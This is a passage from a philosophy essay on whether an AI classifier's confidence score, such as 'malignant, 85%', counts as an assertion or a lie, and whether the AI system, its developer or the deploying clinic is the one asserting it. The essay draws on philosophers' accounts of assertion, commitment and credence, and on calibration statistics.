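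People's willingness to call machines liars cannot settle the matter either. In the experiment reported in *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), Markus Kneer found that participants were about as willing to say that a robot had lied as that a person had. They were also willing to say that the robot intended to deceive, and to blame it. This suggests that the ordinary concept of lying does not exclude machines. But a follower of Mallory can say that the participants were describing events in a fiction, as people do when they say that Iago lied. Kneer's robot also told somebody something, as the chatbot in display D appears to do. His participants might not have applied the word "lie" to a confidence score shown as a percentage beside a label.

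### The function of a score

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) offer a more exact test. They argue that an entity can assert only if its outputs have descriptive functions and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. An output has a descriptive function if it is supposed to be true or informative, not just, say, to sound natural.

In their view, a language model that has only been pre-trained, meaning trained to predict how texts continue, fails this requirement because the function of its outputs is to be probable continuations. Fine-tuning, the further training that follows, can change this if it rewards correct answers. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes a parallel argument about belief. Being false makes a belief defective, but not an act of imagining. A pre-trained model's internal states are defective only if they predict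 text badly, so a false picture of the world would not be a defect if it made prediction easier. When human raters reward truthful answers during fine-tuning, being true can become part of the function of these states, and they can then become beliefs.

A classifier seems to meet the requirement more easily than a chatbot does. A common training rule penalises it by the negative logarithm of the score it gave to the correct label. Suppose that 70% of the training images of a certain kind show malignant lesions. If the classifier gives every such image a malignancy score of *p*, its average penalty is −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*). This is about 0.68 when *p* is 0.85, and it reaches its minimum of about 0.61 when *p* is 0.70. The penalty is therefore lowest when scores match frequencies. If a developer also keeps a classifier because its scores are informative, that adds to the case that the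 scores have a descriptive function. Display A can have this function even though it overstates the risk.

There is more reason to say that the classifier's score has the function of describing lesions than that a pre-trained model's text has the function of describing the world. One could object that the classifier's target is the labels, not the lesions, just as a pre-trained model's target is text. If dermatologists mislabelled some of the training images, the rule would reward scores that reproduced their mistakes. But the developer uses the labels because they are supposed to record which lesions were malignant, especially when they come from biopsies.

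The number in display D is less clearly an assertion. Fine-tuning that rewards correct diagnoses gives a descriptive function to the word "malignant", but not necessarily to "85%". Developers can train a model to attach percentages that match how often it is right. If they instead trained it only on which answers people preferred, and people preferred confident ones, the percentage's function might be to please people rather than to be true, even though the diagnosis in the same sentence is supposed to be true.

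All of this assumes that functions come from a system's history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract on what the internal states of AI models represent, opposes relying on such functions. An alternative has some appeal, because a historical account gives a descriptive function to a trained classifier but not to one that acquired exactly the same numbers by accident, even though both would give every patient the same score.

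### Whether retraining is a sanction

A fuel gauge has a descriptive function and asserts nothing, so Butlin and Viebahn need their other requirement, sanctioning. As Williams and Bayne explain it, sanctioning requires that hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to their doing so, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. For example, when a colleague's diagnoses keep turning out wrong, people stop consulting her, and she notices and is worse off for it.

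Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the last condition with an imaginary thermometer. Users press a button whenever it gives a wrong reading, and after a certain number of presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. Although users keep track of its errors and it responds, it seems implausible that the thermometer makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it.

Retraining a classifier looks very much like a sanction. Suppose the clinic reports every biopsy result to the developer, who retrains the program whenever its scores drift too far from the outcomes. The retraining follows errors and makes them less likely, which is much of what we hope for from a reprimand. The program's later scores also depend on how people judged its earlier ones.

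But retraining does not hurt the classifier or frustrate anything it wants. The penalty in its training rule is a number that the developer's software uses to decide how to change the network. It is also unclear who has been sanctioned, since the version that printed the bad scores may no longer be running once its replacement arrives. If hospitals stop buying the program, the developer loses money, which is a real sanction and a reason to look for the asserter at the company.

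Butlin and Viebahn reach a similar conclusion about chatbots. Human feedback shapes a chatbot's behaviour during fine-tuning, so the chatbot may be sensitive to judgements of its credibility. But they think a system can have interests only if it is conscious or cares about some property of itself or its surroundings, and they see little reason to think chatbots do either. The journal accepted their article in April 2024. Systems that pursue goals through long tasks are better candidates for caring about something than the chatbots of that time, but they could care about completing a task without caring about being believed.

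Williams and Bayne answer that we should expect the mixed result from a proto-asserter. Adults correct a small child who calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur, and she learns from the correction, although losing credibility is not bad for her in any robust sense. Their comparison shows that the requirement may be too strict as a condition for every kind of assertion. But the child already has interests and will come to care whether people believe her, whereas further retraining would not by itself give the classifier any interests.

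*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that we cannot make sense of our conversations with chatbots unless we hold the chatbots themselves responsible for what they say, so we must either broaden our notion of responsibility or conclude that AI utterances are not real speech. Holding the system responsible may be necessary to make sense of display D, where users ask for reasons and object to the answers, but it is not necessary for display A, where a doctor can treat a score as she treats a blood pressure reading.

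### Respect between speakers

Almotahari argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) that language models cannot assert because they cannot respect the people they talk to. He calls this kind of respect "discursive respect" and defines it as a disposition to give proper weight to a conversational partner's goal and to act accordingly. If a stranger at a station asks which platform she needs, a speaker with discursive respect tries to give her a relevant and true answer.

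He argues that paradigm assertions pass on knowledge through cooperation, and that cooperation requires discursive respect. Anyone who has such respect for a partner in a joint activity is owed it in return, because it would be unfair to take the benefit without giving anything back. But we do not owe chatbots this respect. Someone who walks away while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an apology, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is still answering owes it nothing. He concludes that chatbots have no discursive respect for us and therefore cannot make assertions.

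He answers Freiman and Miller in the same way. If the airport employee cares about getting things right for the passengers, they gain knowledge from her through cooperation, but not from the computer. He allows that they can still learn from the computer, perhaps as people learn from a reliable clock or an animal's alarm call.

The best reply is that we may owe a chatbot nothing even if it has the disposition Almotahari describes. He suggests that the duty to return respect depends on a kind of vulnerability, because disrespect can make people feel small. A chatbot could track a user's goal and adjust its answers to it without being vulnerable. If so, the closed tab would show that chatbots cannot be wronged, but not that they fail to cooperate. Almotahari would answer that a disposition which places no obligation on anyone is not respect in the sense that matters. But that answer makes the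 ability to be wronged part of his definition of a speaker, and someone who thinks assertion is about conveying truths need not accept that definition.

His conclusion also applies only to a technical sense of "assertion", tied to the cooperative transmission of knowledge. He allows that young children assert things in the everyday sense, so someone who thinks the chatbot in display D asserts its score could accept his argument and still say that it asserts in the sense in which a child does. Display A is a weak candidate in either sense, because its classifier takes no account of what the doctor wants to know and so lacks even the disposition that a chatbot might have.

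### Thinking about other minds

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, raises a more basic objection. A theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people and to use those states to explain what people do. Tiehen argues that this requires understanding causes, since beliefs and desires cause actions. Drawing on Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal reasoning, he claims that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. He concludes that they have no theory of mind, so they cannot form the intentions about a hearer's mind that Grice's account requires, and therefore cannot perform speech acts.

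Language models do fairly well on theory-of-mind tests. Tiehen responds that they use a different kind of mechanism from humans, and that they do not show a kind of behaviour we should expect if they really had a theory of mind.

Even if he is right about language models, his argument depends on a demanding account of speech. Williams and Bayne point out that adults often communicate through simple habits and cues, without elaborate reasoning about each other's minds. Children under three may be unable to think about other people's thoughts, yet they seem to tell us things. Williams and Bayne suggest that proto-assertion may need only some sensitivity to what the audience knows and needs. A chatbot may have that sensitivity, since it can explain a diagnosis differently to a doctor and to a frightened patient, but the classifier in display A does not respond to its audience.

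*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models understand the link between what people say and what they believe, using a paradox named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. In Moore's paradox, the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it, and then says she doesn't. If she is only reading the words from a worksheet, the absurdity disappears.

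The researchers wrote 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and made three sentences from each by adding "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentences), the harmless "but that's okay", or the contradictory "but it isn't". They told 12 models that a woman called Robin had sincerely said one of these sentences, and asked whether it made sense. On the whole, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, then Moore's sentences, then the contradictions. People rank them in the same order. Rewording the sentences made little difference. But when the researchers said that Robin was reading the statement from a worksheet and adding a comment, the models accepted Moore's sentences far more often. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 when they did not, compared with 6 and 15 points for the harmless sentences.

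The models thus seem to distinguish asserting words from merely producing them, but a further experiment suggests that they don't do this by reasoning about the speaker. The researchers described 12 situations that varied Robin's evidence, beliefs and other factors, and asked each model what she would be likely to say in each. Separately, they gave the model her words and asked which situation she was likely to be in. If a model interprets speakers by considering what they would say, its answers to the two questions should match. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but cannot bring herself to believe it. Most models predicted that she would say it was not safe, yet many of them also answered that "It is safe, but I don't believe it" could have come from her.

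The researchers tested every model with and without reasoning, and the two sets of answers matched in every situation in only four of these 24 settings. Reasoning made one kind of mismatch more common. Without it, the model families accepted between 2% and 34% of the situations in which, by their own answers, Robin would not have uttered Moore's sentence. With reasoning, they accepted between 27% and 58%. Some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences.

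This gives Tiehen some support, since the models reached sensible judgements, apparently without reasoning about a mind. But the evidence is limited. The sentences followed English templates, 11 of the 12 models were open-weight, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal how it reached its answer. The study also concerned Robin's statements, not the models' own. A model could apply the rule correctly to Robin even if its own "I am 85% sure" expressed no belief.

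### Whether there is a credence to express

If an AI system asserts a score sincerely, the score should express something in the system, most obviously a credence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute credences to these models generally mean it literally. They also argue that the credences plausibly exist, though the evidence is inconclusive, and that even if they do exist, the methods for measuring them may be so unreliable that most of the attributions are false.

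They support the claim about literal meaning by ruling out other interpretations. Researchers attribute to models degrees of confidence about films, medicine and much else, so they cannot just be talking about the probability of the next word. They also want more than useful percentages. Many researchers say they want models to be honest about their own confidence, and note that a model could produce well-calibrated numbers merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry would make no sense unless they thought the model had its own confidence to report.

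Keeling and Street describe three ways of measuring a model's credence, or degree of confidence. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is. They can ask it a question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. Or they can ask it whether a claim is true or false and look at the probability it assigns to the word "true" before it produces any text. These methods can give different results. A chatbot might write that it is 85% sure a lesion is malignant, call it malignant in only 60 of 100 attempts, and assign a probability of 0.75 to "true". If the chatbot has a credence, we would still have to decide which of these numbers, if any, measures it. Hofweber and colleagues propose an account of credence based on the model's internal probabilities for the next piece of text. On such an account, the written "85%" would be a report that could be wrong about the chatbot's own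 state.

Display A has the opposite problem. The value 0.85 is in the last layer of the network and produces the figure on the screen, but it is doubtful that this value is a credence. Hofweber and colleagues point out that we can learn about wildlife from tracks in the snow, even though the snow has no knowledge of wildlife. In much the same way, the classifier's 0.85 carries information about the lesion, but the program doesn't use it as a belief, for instance by combining it with other beliefs or acting on it.

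If we still call the network's value a credence, then in display B the network would be stating a probability that it does not hold, because the developer has corrected the score to 70% but the network's own value is still 0.85. The most accurate of the four displays would then be the insincere one. A defender could answer that the correction is part of the AI system, so the system as a whole has a credence of 0.7. But the same would be true of any other step the developer added after the network, including the one in display C that raises the number to make people rely on it. The system's credence would then be whatever figure it was built to show, so it could never be insincere.

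For display D, researchers could at least look for the missing connection. Marks and Tegmark changed what a model treated as true by altering its internal activity. Researchers could similarly alter whatever internal state tracks how likely a lesion is to be malignant, and check whether the percentage in the chatbot's answer changes too. If the chatbot still wrote "85%" after the change, the number would probably be a phrase it had learned to use rather than a report of its confidence.

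## The view that the developer or deployer asserts the score

On the third view, the score is an assertion that a company makes through its software, so if the score is a lie, the company is lying. In display A, people at the company that sells the classifier decided to show a percentage beside the word "malignant", and the company, unlike the classifier, suffers when people stop trusting the classifier. The company making the assertion may be the developer, which built the classifier, or the deployer, such as a clinic that uses it on its patients.

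### Speaking through somebody else

Suppose an airline's board approves a statement that flights to Lisbon will resume in May, and a spokesperson reads it to reporters. The board knew what it was approving, and the airline is responsible for the statement. The spokesperson only had to read it, and it hardly matters whether she believes it.

A reporter then asks whether fares will rise, and she says no. The board did not approve her answer and learns of it from the next day's newspaper. The airline still has to stand by it or correct it, because it gave her the job of answering questions. This time the board had authorised a kind of statement in advance, and only the spokesperson knew the content when she spoke.

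Williams and Bayne report that Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two kinds of proxy. Someone who reads from a script conveys an assertion made by the principal, the party she speaks for. A spokesperson who is free to interpret the principal's position makes her own assertions about what the principal believes. She therefore needs the abilities of an ordinary speaker, and others can sanction her if she misrepresents the principal.

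An institution's weather forecast fits neither description. Suppose a national weather service publishes a chance of rain for each of 10,000 villages every morning. A computer calculates the figures, and no employee reads the one for any particular village. A farmer who sees "rain, 70%" will still say that the weather service gave a 70% chance, and he will complain to the service if it rains on only half the days with that forecast. The service authorised the procedure and is responsible for its results. If the service asserts its forecasts, then an institution can assert something that none of its members has considered. A confidence score is more like this forecast than like anything the airline's spokesperson said.

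### Software as a proxy

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, compares programs that compose messages to a child acting as a proxy. Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter, Lisa, to buy whole wheat flour. He doesn't know the price or the brands, so he leaves the details to her. Lisa has to be able to talk to the shopkeeper, but if anyone asks why she bought whole wheat flour, Bart has to answer. In the same way, a program can supply the words while the company that deploys it takes responsibility for them.

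Nickel thinks it absurd to hold a computer to account for an assertion, so unless the computer speaks for someone, there may be nobody to hold to account. He also sees that a company could exploit this arrangement. If its program sold tickets at the old price after a recent rise, the company might disown the sales by claiming that they did not reflect its intentions. He expects legal and institutional norms to partly settle whom a computer speaks for.

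It is unclear whether the classifier in display A is sophisticated enough to be a proxy in Nickel's sense. He excludes thermometers, because a designer who knows the temperature can predict the reading without looking. He also excludes a sign that shows each driver at a drive-through restaurant what number customer she is, although its message changes with every car. A route planner qualifies, because it combines many sources of information and can produce directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that no one has ever considered. The classifier resembles the route planner in that its developer cannot look at a photograph and predict the score. But its use of language is as simple as the sign's, since it only puts a number in a fixed place. A company might still speak through a device that is too simple to be a speaker itself, as the restaurant arguably does through its sign.

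A more serious difficulty is limiting which outputs count as assertions. Williams and Bayne note that on Arora's proxy account, talking clocks and thermometers make proxy assertions. If a thermometer's maker asserts every temperature it displays, instrument readings can no longer be contrasted with assertions. A defender of the third view needs to identify some feature that separates the skin classifier from the thermometer.

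Whether a company asserts the score may depend on its relationship with the reader. A family that buys a thermometer takes its own readings. A clinic that sends a patient a letter under its own name saying "malignant, 85%" is telling her the outcome of an examination she asked for. By this test, the clinic more plausibly asserts the score than the developer, which only sold it a tool. A developer that offers an app directly to patients falls somewhere between the two.

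Williams and Bayne object that chatbot conversations usually have no clear principal, because a program generates the answers without direct human involvement. They acknowledge a clearer case from Green and Michel's *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022), in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever the system issues. They reply that this case covers only organisations that have given a program such a blanket endorsement. That is a fair criticism of a general theory of chatbots, but it does not apply to the clinic, which uses its classifier much as the police department uses its system.

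Display D fits the proxy view less well. If someone shows a mole to a general-purpose chatbot, the company behind it may never have offered to diagnose anything. The "I" in "I am 85% sure it is malignant" also cannot refer to anyone at the company, because nobody there has a view about the mole. By contrast, Nickel imagines an automatic letter that tells a patient "We are sorry to deliver bad news", where "we" can refer to the clinic's staff.

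### The two duties of an asserter

Commitment accounts of assertion fit the view that the developer or deployer asserts the score, because a company can be accountable for a claim even if nobody there has a belief about the lesion being scored.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, explain that in Brandom's philosophy, speakers keep track of what each of them is committed to and entitled to say. Brandom calls this "deontic scorekeeping". A speaker who makes a claim is also committed to whatever follows from it. Someone who says that an object is made wholly of copper, for example, is committed to its conducting electricity and to its not being aluminium. Claims can also commit speakers to actions. Brandom's example of a speaker who does not grasp such a commitment is a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but is not about to grab a favourite toy and run.

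On this account, a company that asserts "malignant, 85%" is also committed to a 15% chance that the lesion is benign. If it refunds the cost of any biopsy that finds no cancer, and budgets for 30 refunds per 100 such scores, its budget matches a 70% chance of malignancy. Patients could then reasonably doubt that the company means the 85% it shows them.

Brandom also discusses a parrot that squawks "That is red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but he regards it as at most a measuring instrument, which labels red things without describing them. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like these squawks, and that a person has to vouch for the machine before others can use its output to justify a belief. If someone disputes the output, the person who vouched cannot defend it by replying that the machine said so, because that reply excuses making the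 claim but gives no reason to think it true.

Marsili (2024) argues in *The definition of assertion* that talk of commitment conflates two duties. The first is accountability, which means that others may criticise the speaker if the claim is false. The second is discursive responsibility, which means that the speaker has to defend the claim or take it back if someone legitimately challenges it.

A speaker can be open to blame for a false claim without having a duty to defend it, and vice versa. Suppose a man at a dinner says "I bet they are in bed together" about two absent colleagues. If someone asks how he knows, he can answer that he was only guessing, so he doesn't have to defend the claim. But if he never invited one of them and had begged the other to stay at the office, people can fairly blame him for what he said, because he had reason to think it was false. Conversely, someone who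 agrees to argue for an absurd thesis as an exercise has to defend it, but nobody can fairly blame him if it is false.

Marsili holds that an assertion involves both duties, and that the speaker must also express the proposition explicitly and present it as true. He uses the last condition to answer Pagin's objection about a speaker who announces that she hereby commits herself to a proposition. She takes on the duties but does not present the proposition as true.

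### What the duties mean for a percentage

If the company asserts anything by displaying "85%", it asserts that the probability of malignancy is 85%, not outright that the lesion is malignant. In Marsili's treatment of guesses, someone who says "I guess that Luca kissed Mara" can dismiss the question "Is that true?" by saying that he doesn't know. Similarly, if a patient asks "Is it really malignant?", the company can reply that it only said 85%, but it has no such reply to "Is it really 85%?"

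Suppose a biopsy then finds that the lesion is benign. This does not refute the 85% score, because if the score is right, about 15 in every 100 such lesions are benign. One lesion could refute only a score of 0% or 100%. According to Marsili, Brandom counts only incompatible assertions as challenges to a claim, and on that narrow view "It was benign" does not challenge the score. The result is still weak evidence against the score, since a benign lesion is twice as likely if the correct figure is 70% as if it is 85%.

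A series of cases can provide much stronger evidence against the score than a single case can. Suppose the company shows "malignant, 85%" for 100 lesions, and 70 of them prove malignant. If the cases are independent and each had an 85% chance of being malignant, the expected number is 85 and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.85 × 0.15), or about 3.6. The result is about 4.2 standard deviations below the expected number. A result of 70 or fewer would occur about once in 10,000 such series, so the company would have to withdraw the figure or find some other explanation.

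Ten cases would not be enough. Seven malignant lesions out of ten would be the same proportion, but a result of seven or fewer occurs about 18% of the time even when 85% is correct. The cases also have to be independent. If many of the photographs came from one faulty camera, the errors would tend to occur together, and the 100 cases would be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

The company's accountability for a percentage and its defence of that percentage therefore both depend on a series of outcomes. Marsili, unlike Brandom, counts "How do you know?" as a challenge, and the company can answer it with records of earlier lesions that received the same score. The records support the number in display B, but in display A they show 70%, so the company has to take the number back. In either case, the records contain nothing about this patient. She might point out that her mole has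 not changed since childhood, which the photograph cannot show. A dermatologist could then lower the estimate, whereas the company can only produce the same records again.

The company has these duties even if it gives people no way to complain. Marsili distinguishes what others are entitled to do from what they are able to do. Someone who lies in a prank call from an isolated telephone box may never be caught, but people would be entitled to blame him. Similarly, a patient who cannot reach anyone at the company is still entitled to hold it responsible for the score.

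### One general claim or many particular ones

The hardest question for the third view is how a company can assert a score when nobody there has seen the score or examined the lesion. Marsili leaves open whether a speaker must take on a commitment knowingly and intentionally. If so, the company seems unable to commit itself to the score.

One reply is that the company asserts each score, because it knowingly endorsed in advance whatever the classifier would show. Someone who signs a stack of blank forms and hands them to an assistant is responsible for what the assistant writes on them. In another of Nickel's examples, which supports this reply, a coffee retailer pays engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops. Nickel counts the false directions as insincere in a sense, because someone designed the system to depart from the truth. The retailer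 doesn't need to know who is driving where for each misled driver to receive a false answer to her own question.

The other reply is that the company makes one general claim, that about 85% of the lesions scored 85% are malignant, and likewise for every other score. It makes this claim in its manual, or by choosing to show percentages. Each score is then a reading, which the patient combines with the general claim to reach a conclusion about her own lesion. People at the company can test the general claim and know that it is true. This reply fits Goldberg's point that the makers of a thermometer vouch for its general reliability and not for a particular temperature.

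The duty to defend the number is a better guide than the 100-case test to whether someone is making the general claim. A dermatologist who says "85%" can defend her number by discussing the particular lesion, whereas the company can defend its number only by defending the general claim. The 100-case test doesn't show this difference. Only a series of cases can show that the company's number is wrong, but a single benign biopsy wouldn't show that the dermatologist's number is wrong either, and nobody concludes that she was only making a claim about her estimates in general.

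Software updates also suggest that the company is making a general claim about the software rather than a separate assertion about each lesion. Suppose the developer installs a new version overnight, and a photograph that scored 85% on Monday scores 60% on Tuesday. Both versions may be well calibrated. If the company asserted on each day how likely this lesion is to be malignant, it seems to have contradicted itself, but it can consistently make a general claim about each version. A defender of particular assertions can reply that each score is relative to what that version extracts from the image, but then each assertion adds little to what the general claim already implied.

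The general claim has problems too. If a server mixes up two patients' results, a claim about a million patients stays true, but those two patients have received wrong information and the company owes them a correction. A defender can reply that the company also claims to show each patient the score for her own photograph.

Cases where malignancy rates differ between groups of patients are harder. Suppose half of the lesions scored 85% are on light skin, and 95% of those are malignant, while the other half are on dark skin, and 75% of those are malignant. Overall, 85% are malignant, so the general claim is true. But a patient with dark skin reads "85%" when the company's own records show a figure of 75% for patients like her. It is easier to explain what was wrong with her score if the company asserted that score, and not only the general claim. But the explanation would still need a reason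 to group patients by skin colour, since grouping them by age or the position of the lesion would give yet another figure.

The general claim seems more plausible when a developer sells a classifier to doctors, who know they are using a tool. A particular assertion is more plausible when a clinic writes to a patient about her own result. In the developer's case, a defender of the third view must then concede that the number on the screen is a reading. The developer asserts a guarantee that accompanies the reading, and only the guarantee can be a lie, so a developer who knows about the 70% and shows "85%" to 100 patients has told them one lie rather than 100.

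### Responsibility gaps

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher Guido Löhr argues that proxy accounts leave nobody answerable for some utterances. An assertion creates an obligation to a particular person. Someone who tells a friend about a bank's Sunday opening hours owes the truth to that friend, not to the public. Löhr accepts that when a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, Amazon owes her the chocolate. But he imagines a future Alexa that keeps learning from its owner after she buys it. It tells her that the sun is shining when it isn't, or fails to turn on the oven at six o'clock. Amazon could neither predict nor control these mistakes. If its technicians find no fault, they will say that the device still has to learn. Responsibility normally requires some control and foresight, so Löhr concludes that neither the company nor its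 engineers answer for the particular mistake.

The argument applies less well to display A. If the classifier does not change after release, patients use the same version that the developer tested. The developer cannot predict what score a new photograph will receive, but it can estimate how often lesions with a given score will prove malignant. It had that information available when it chose to show the scores.

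For systems that do continue to learn, the best answer is that people can accept responsibility for things they neither control nor foresee. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes the money if the friend fails to pay, even if the failure is a surprise. On a commitment account, assertion is similar, because a speaker becomes answerable for a claim by making it. A lack of foresight may still excuse her, but as Marsili points out, an excuse presupposes a responsibility to be excused from. A medieval speaker who said that the sun goes round the earth had good reasons and deserves no blame, but he was still accountable for the claim. Löhr himself says that we would not speak of a responsibility gap where the agent has an excuse. "It is still learning" sounds like an excuse, so it suggests that Amazon had something to answer for.

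This answer works only if the company accepted the commitment. Sparrow and Flenady warn that we may treat people unjustly if we hold them responsible for outputs that they did not vouch for and could not check. It would be unjust to blame a nurse for a score that her employer requires her to read out, but it is not obviously unjust to blame a company that could have shown the label without a percentage. Vouching for a machine also does not always require a complete explanation of how it works. Sparrow and Flenady suggest that it may be enough if a person with a record of sound judgement has observed that the machine is reliable over time. A developer with good records of outcomes can meet that standard even if it cannot explain individual scores.

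Löhr concedes that Amazon becomes responsible if the errors continue for months. He describes this as liability for a defective product and essentially a broken promise that the product will not consistently give false information. This is close to the reply that the company makes one general claim. A railway that prints a wrong departure time owes an apology to each passenger who misses the train, although it never had any of them in mind. This example counts against an objection Löhr could still make, that a general claim to the public does not explain what the company owes to one misinformed user. His argument is strongest where the company has made no relevant claim, as when a general-purpose chatbot attaches a percentage to a photograph of a mole.

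### What a disclaimer withdraws

A company may try to avoid the commitment with a disclaimer, and how much it withdraws depends on the wording. "This is not a diagnosis" means the patient shouldn't treat "malignant" as settled, but it doesn't withdraw the 85% score, which already allows for the lesion being benign. "Results may be inaccurate" is ambiguous. It may mean only that some lesions scored 85% are benign, which the score already implies. If it means that far fewer than 85% of them may be malignant, it withdraws the general claim. "Scores are for ordering cases by urgency and are not probabilities" replaces that claim with a weaker one, that higher scores go with a higher risk.

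Löhr's imagined manual for the future Alexa tells buyers not to expect the device to get everything right immediately, but says that the device will have adapted to them completely after a year or so. The company thus avoids a commitment about the first months by making one about the later period.

A disclaimer can also turn an assertion into something like a guess. The company could then answer "How do you know?" by saying that the figure was only indicative. But the man who said "I bet" at the dinner was also only guessing, and people could still blame him because he knew better. They could blame a developer for much the same reason if the developer has seen the 70% in the records but shows "85%, for information only".

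It also matters whether the reader knows about the disclaimer. Someone who says "I guess" hedges in the same sentence as the claim, but a company may show "85%" in large type on a screen and put the hedge on page 40 of a manual. A patient who sees only the screen has good reason to take the number as unhedged. The company can decline a commitment by telling her about the disclaimer before she relies on the score, but it cannot release itself afterwards, because the commitment was to her.

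Suppose the company clearly states that it makes no claim about what its scores indicate. On Sparrow and Flenady's account, the scores then justify nothing until someone else vouches for them. A clinic could compare several hundred scores with biopsy results and vouch for the classifier to its own patients, which would move the responsibility from the developer to the deployer. A patient who uses the app at home can't make that comparison, because she has only one mole and no records. If the company means its disclaimer, it has given her no reason to believe the 85%, and it is hard to see why it shows her the number.

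## Which norms a stated probability must meet: truth, knowledge and sincerity

Suppose someone does assert the score, whether the AI system, the company behind it or a doctor who tells a patient, "This lesion is 85% likely to be malignant." Philosophers have worked out the norms of assertion mostly for plain statements such as "It is raining". A stated probability is harder to judge, because whether the lesion turns out to be malignant or benign doesn't show by itself whether the doctor should have said 85%. Whether she spoke truly, knew what she asserted or lied depends first on what the number describes.

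### Three readings of "85% likely"

On the output reading, the speaker reports what the model computed. On the frequency reading, the statement means that 85% of lesions with the same raw score are malignant. On the credence reading, the speaker expresses a credence of 0.85 that this lesion is malignant, rather than reporting anything about a model or a set of cases.

The output and frequency readings make each display true or false, with opposite results:

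| Display | Output reading: the network's raw score was this figure | Frequency reading: this share of lesions with that raw score are malignant |
|---|---|---|
| A: 85% | True | False |
| B: 70% | False | True |
| C: 85% | True, by luck | False |

Display C is true on the output reading only because the developer happened to raise it to the value the network had originally produced. If he had stopped at 80%, the display would have been false. The results also depend on which steps count as part of "the model". If the model includes the correction for past outcomes, display B reports its output correctly and display C does not. If it includes every step up to the screen, no display can be false.

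The frequency reading is more useful to a patient if she treats the figure as approximate. Suppose the developer's 70% comes from 200 past lesions. If they are a random sample, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, so the rate among all such lesions could easily be 67% or 73%. Display B is true if "70%" means "about 70%". The figures in displays A and C are more than four standard errors from 70%, so those displays are false even when read as approximate.

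The truth norm is harder to apply to the credence reading. A doctor who says "My credence that the lesion is malignant is 0.85" reports a fact about herself, and the report is false if her credence is 0.70. But people can also express a state without reporting it, as when someone says "Ouch". If the doctor is expressing a credence of 0.85, nothing about the lesion makes that credence true, because the lesion is either malignant or benign. A credence of 0.85 is more accurate than 0.70 if the lesion is malignant and less accurate if it is benign, but the truth norm requires assertions to be true, not just fairly accurate.

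The philosopher Sarah Moss defends a version of the credence reading in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018). One of her arguments uses a case in which a criminal in Paris says that James Bond is unlikely to be in London. An eavesdropper in London with better information can say "No, it's not", and add that Bond is almost certainly there. If the criminal had only been describing his own evidence, he would have been right, and the eavesdropper would have had nothing to contradict. Similarly, a dermatologist who has examined the lesion can reject "85% likely" without doubting what the network computed or what the records show.

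*On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be*, an unfinished critique of Moss's book, draws a different conclusion from the example. Suppose the criminal says that it is 0.1 likely that Bond is in London. "No, it's not" now sounds wrong, because the forecast explicitly allows that Bond might be there. Someone who knows where Bond is can only call the forecast inaccurate. According to the critique, forecasts have degrees of accuracy but no truth value, so giving one is not asserting anything. The critique compares forecasts with verdicts. A jury can find a defendant not guilty even if every juror privately thinks he did it, and someone who rejects the verdict need not be denying anything about what the jurors believe.

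If that is right, a confidence score on the credence reading is not an assertion and cannot be a lie. But a doctor who hears "85%" can reply "No, it's nearer 70%", which sounds natural and seems to contradict the score. It seems premature to conclude that numerical forecasts aren't assertions just because one form of denial sounds odd.

### The knowledge norm

Apart from the lottery cases that Williamson used, the evidence for the knowledge norm comes mostly from how people talk.

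Moore's paradox has a second version, with "know" in place of "believe". "The lesion is malignant, but I don't know that it is" might be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. Benton, in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, explains that a speaker who asserts the first half represents herself as knowing it, and then denies that she does. He argues that weaker norms explain this less easily. A person could have good reasons to believe that the lesion is malignant and good reasons to believe that she doesn't know it. A norm that required only good reasons would permit her to assert both halves of the sentence.

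Listeners' replies also suggest that speakers should assert only what they know. Listeners can usually answer an assertion with "How do you know?", although the speaker has said nothing about knowing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* credits Peter Unger with noticing this, and adds that the speaker cannot escape the question by replying that she never claimed to know. "Do you know that?" is a more aggressive challenge, and a listener who says "You don't know that!" rejects her authority outright. Similarly, a patient who asks "Is it malignant?" wants much the same information as one who asks "Do you know whether it is malignant?" A doctor who cannot answer the first question will say "I don't know", though the patient didn't ask what she knows.

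Speakers who don't know something can hedge with "I think" or "probably". A doctor who says "It is 85% likely to be malignant" looks like she is hedging too, since she can sensibly add that she doesn't know whether the lesion is malignant. But she cannot comfortably add that she doesn't know how likely it is, and it is fair to ask her, "How do you know it's 85%?" So if the knowledge norm applies to her statement, she must know the probability but need not know the diagnosis.

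What the knowledge norm requires is fairly clear on the output and frequency readings. Someone who reads the network's log can know that the raw score was 0.85. A developer with good records can know that about 70% of such lesions are malignant, but nobody can know that 85% are, because that is false. On the credence reading, it is unclear what there is to know.

### Whether a credence can be knowledge

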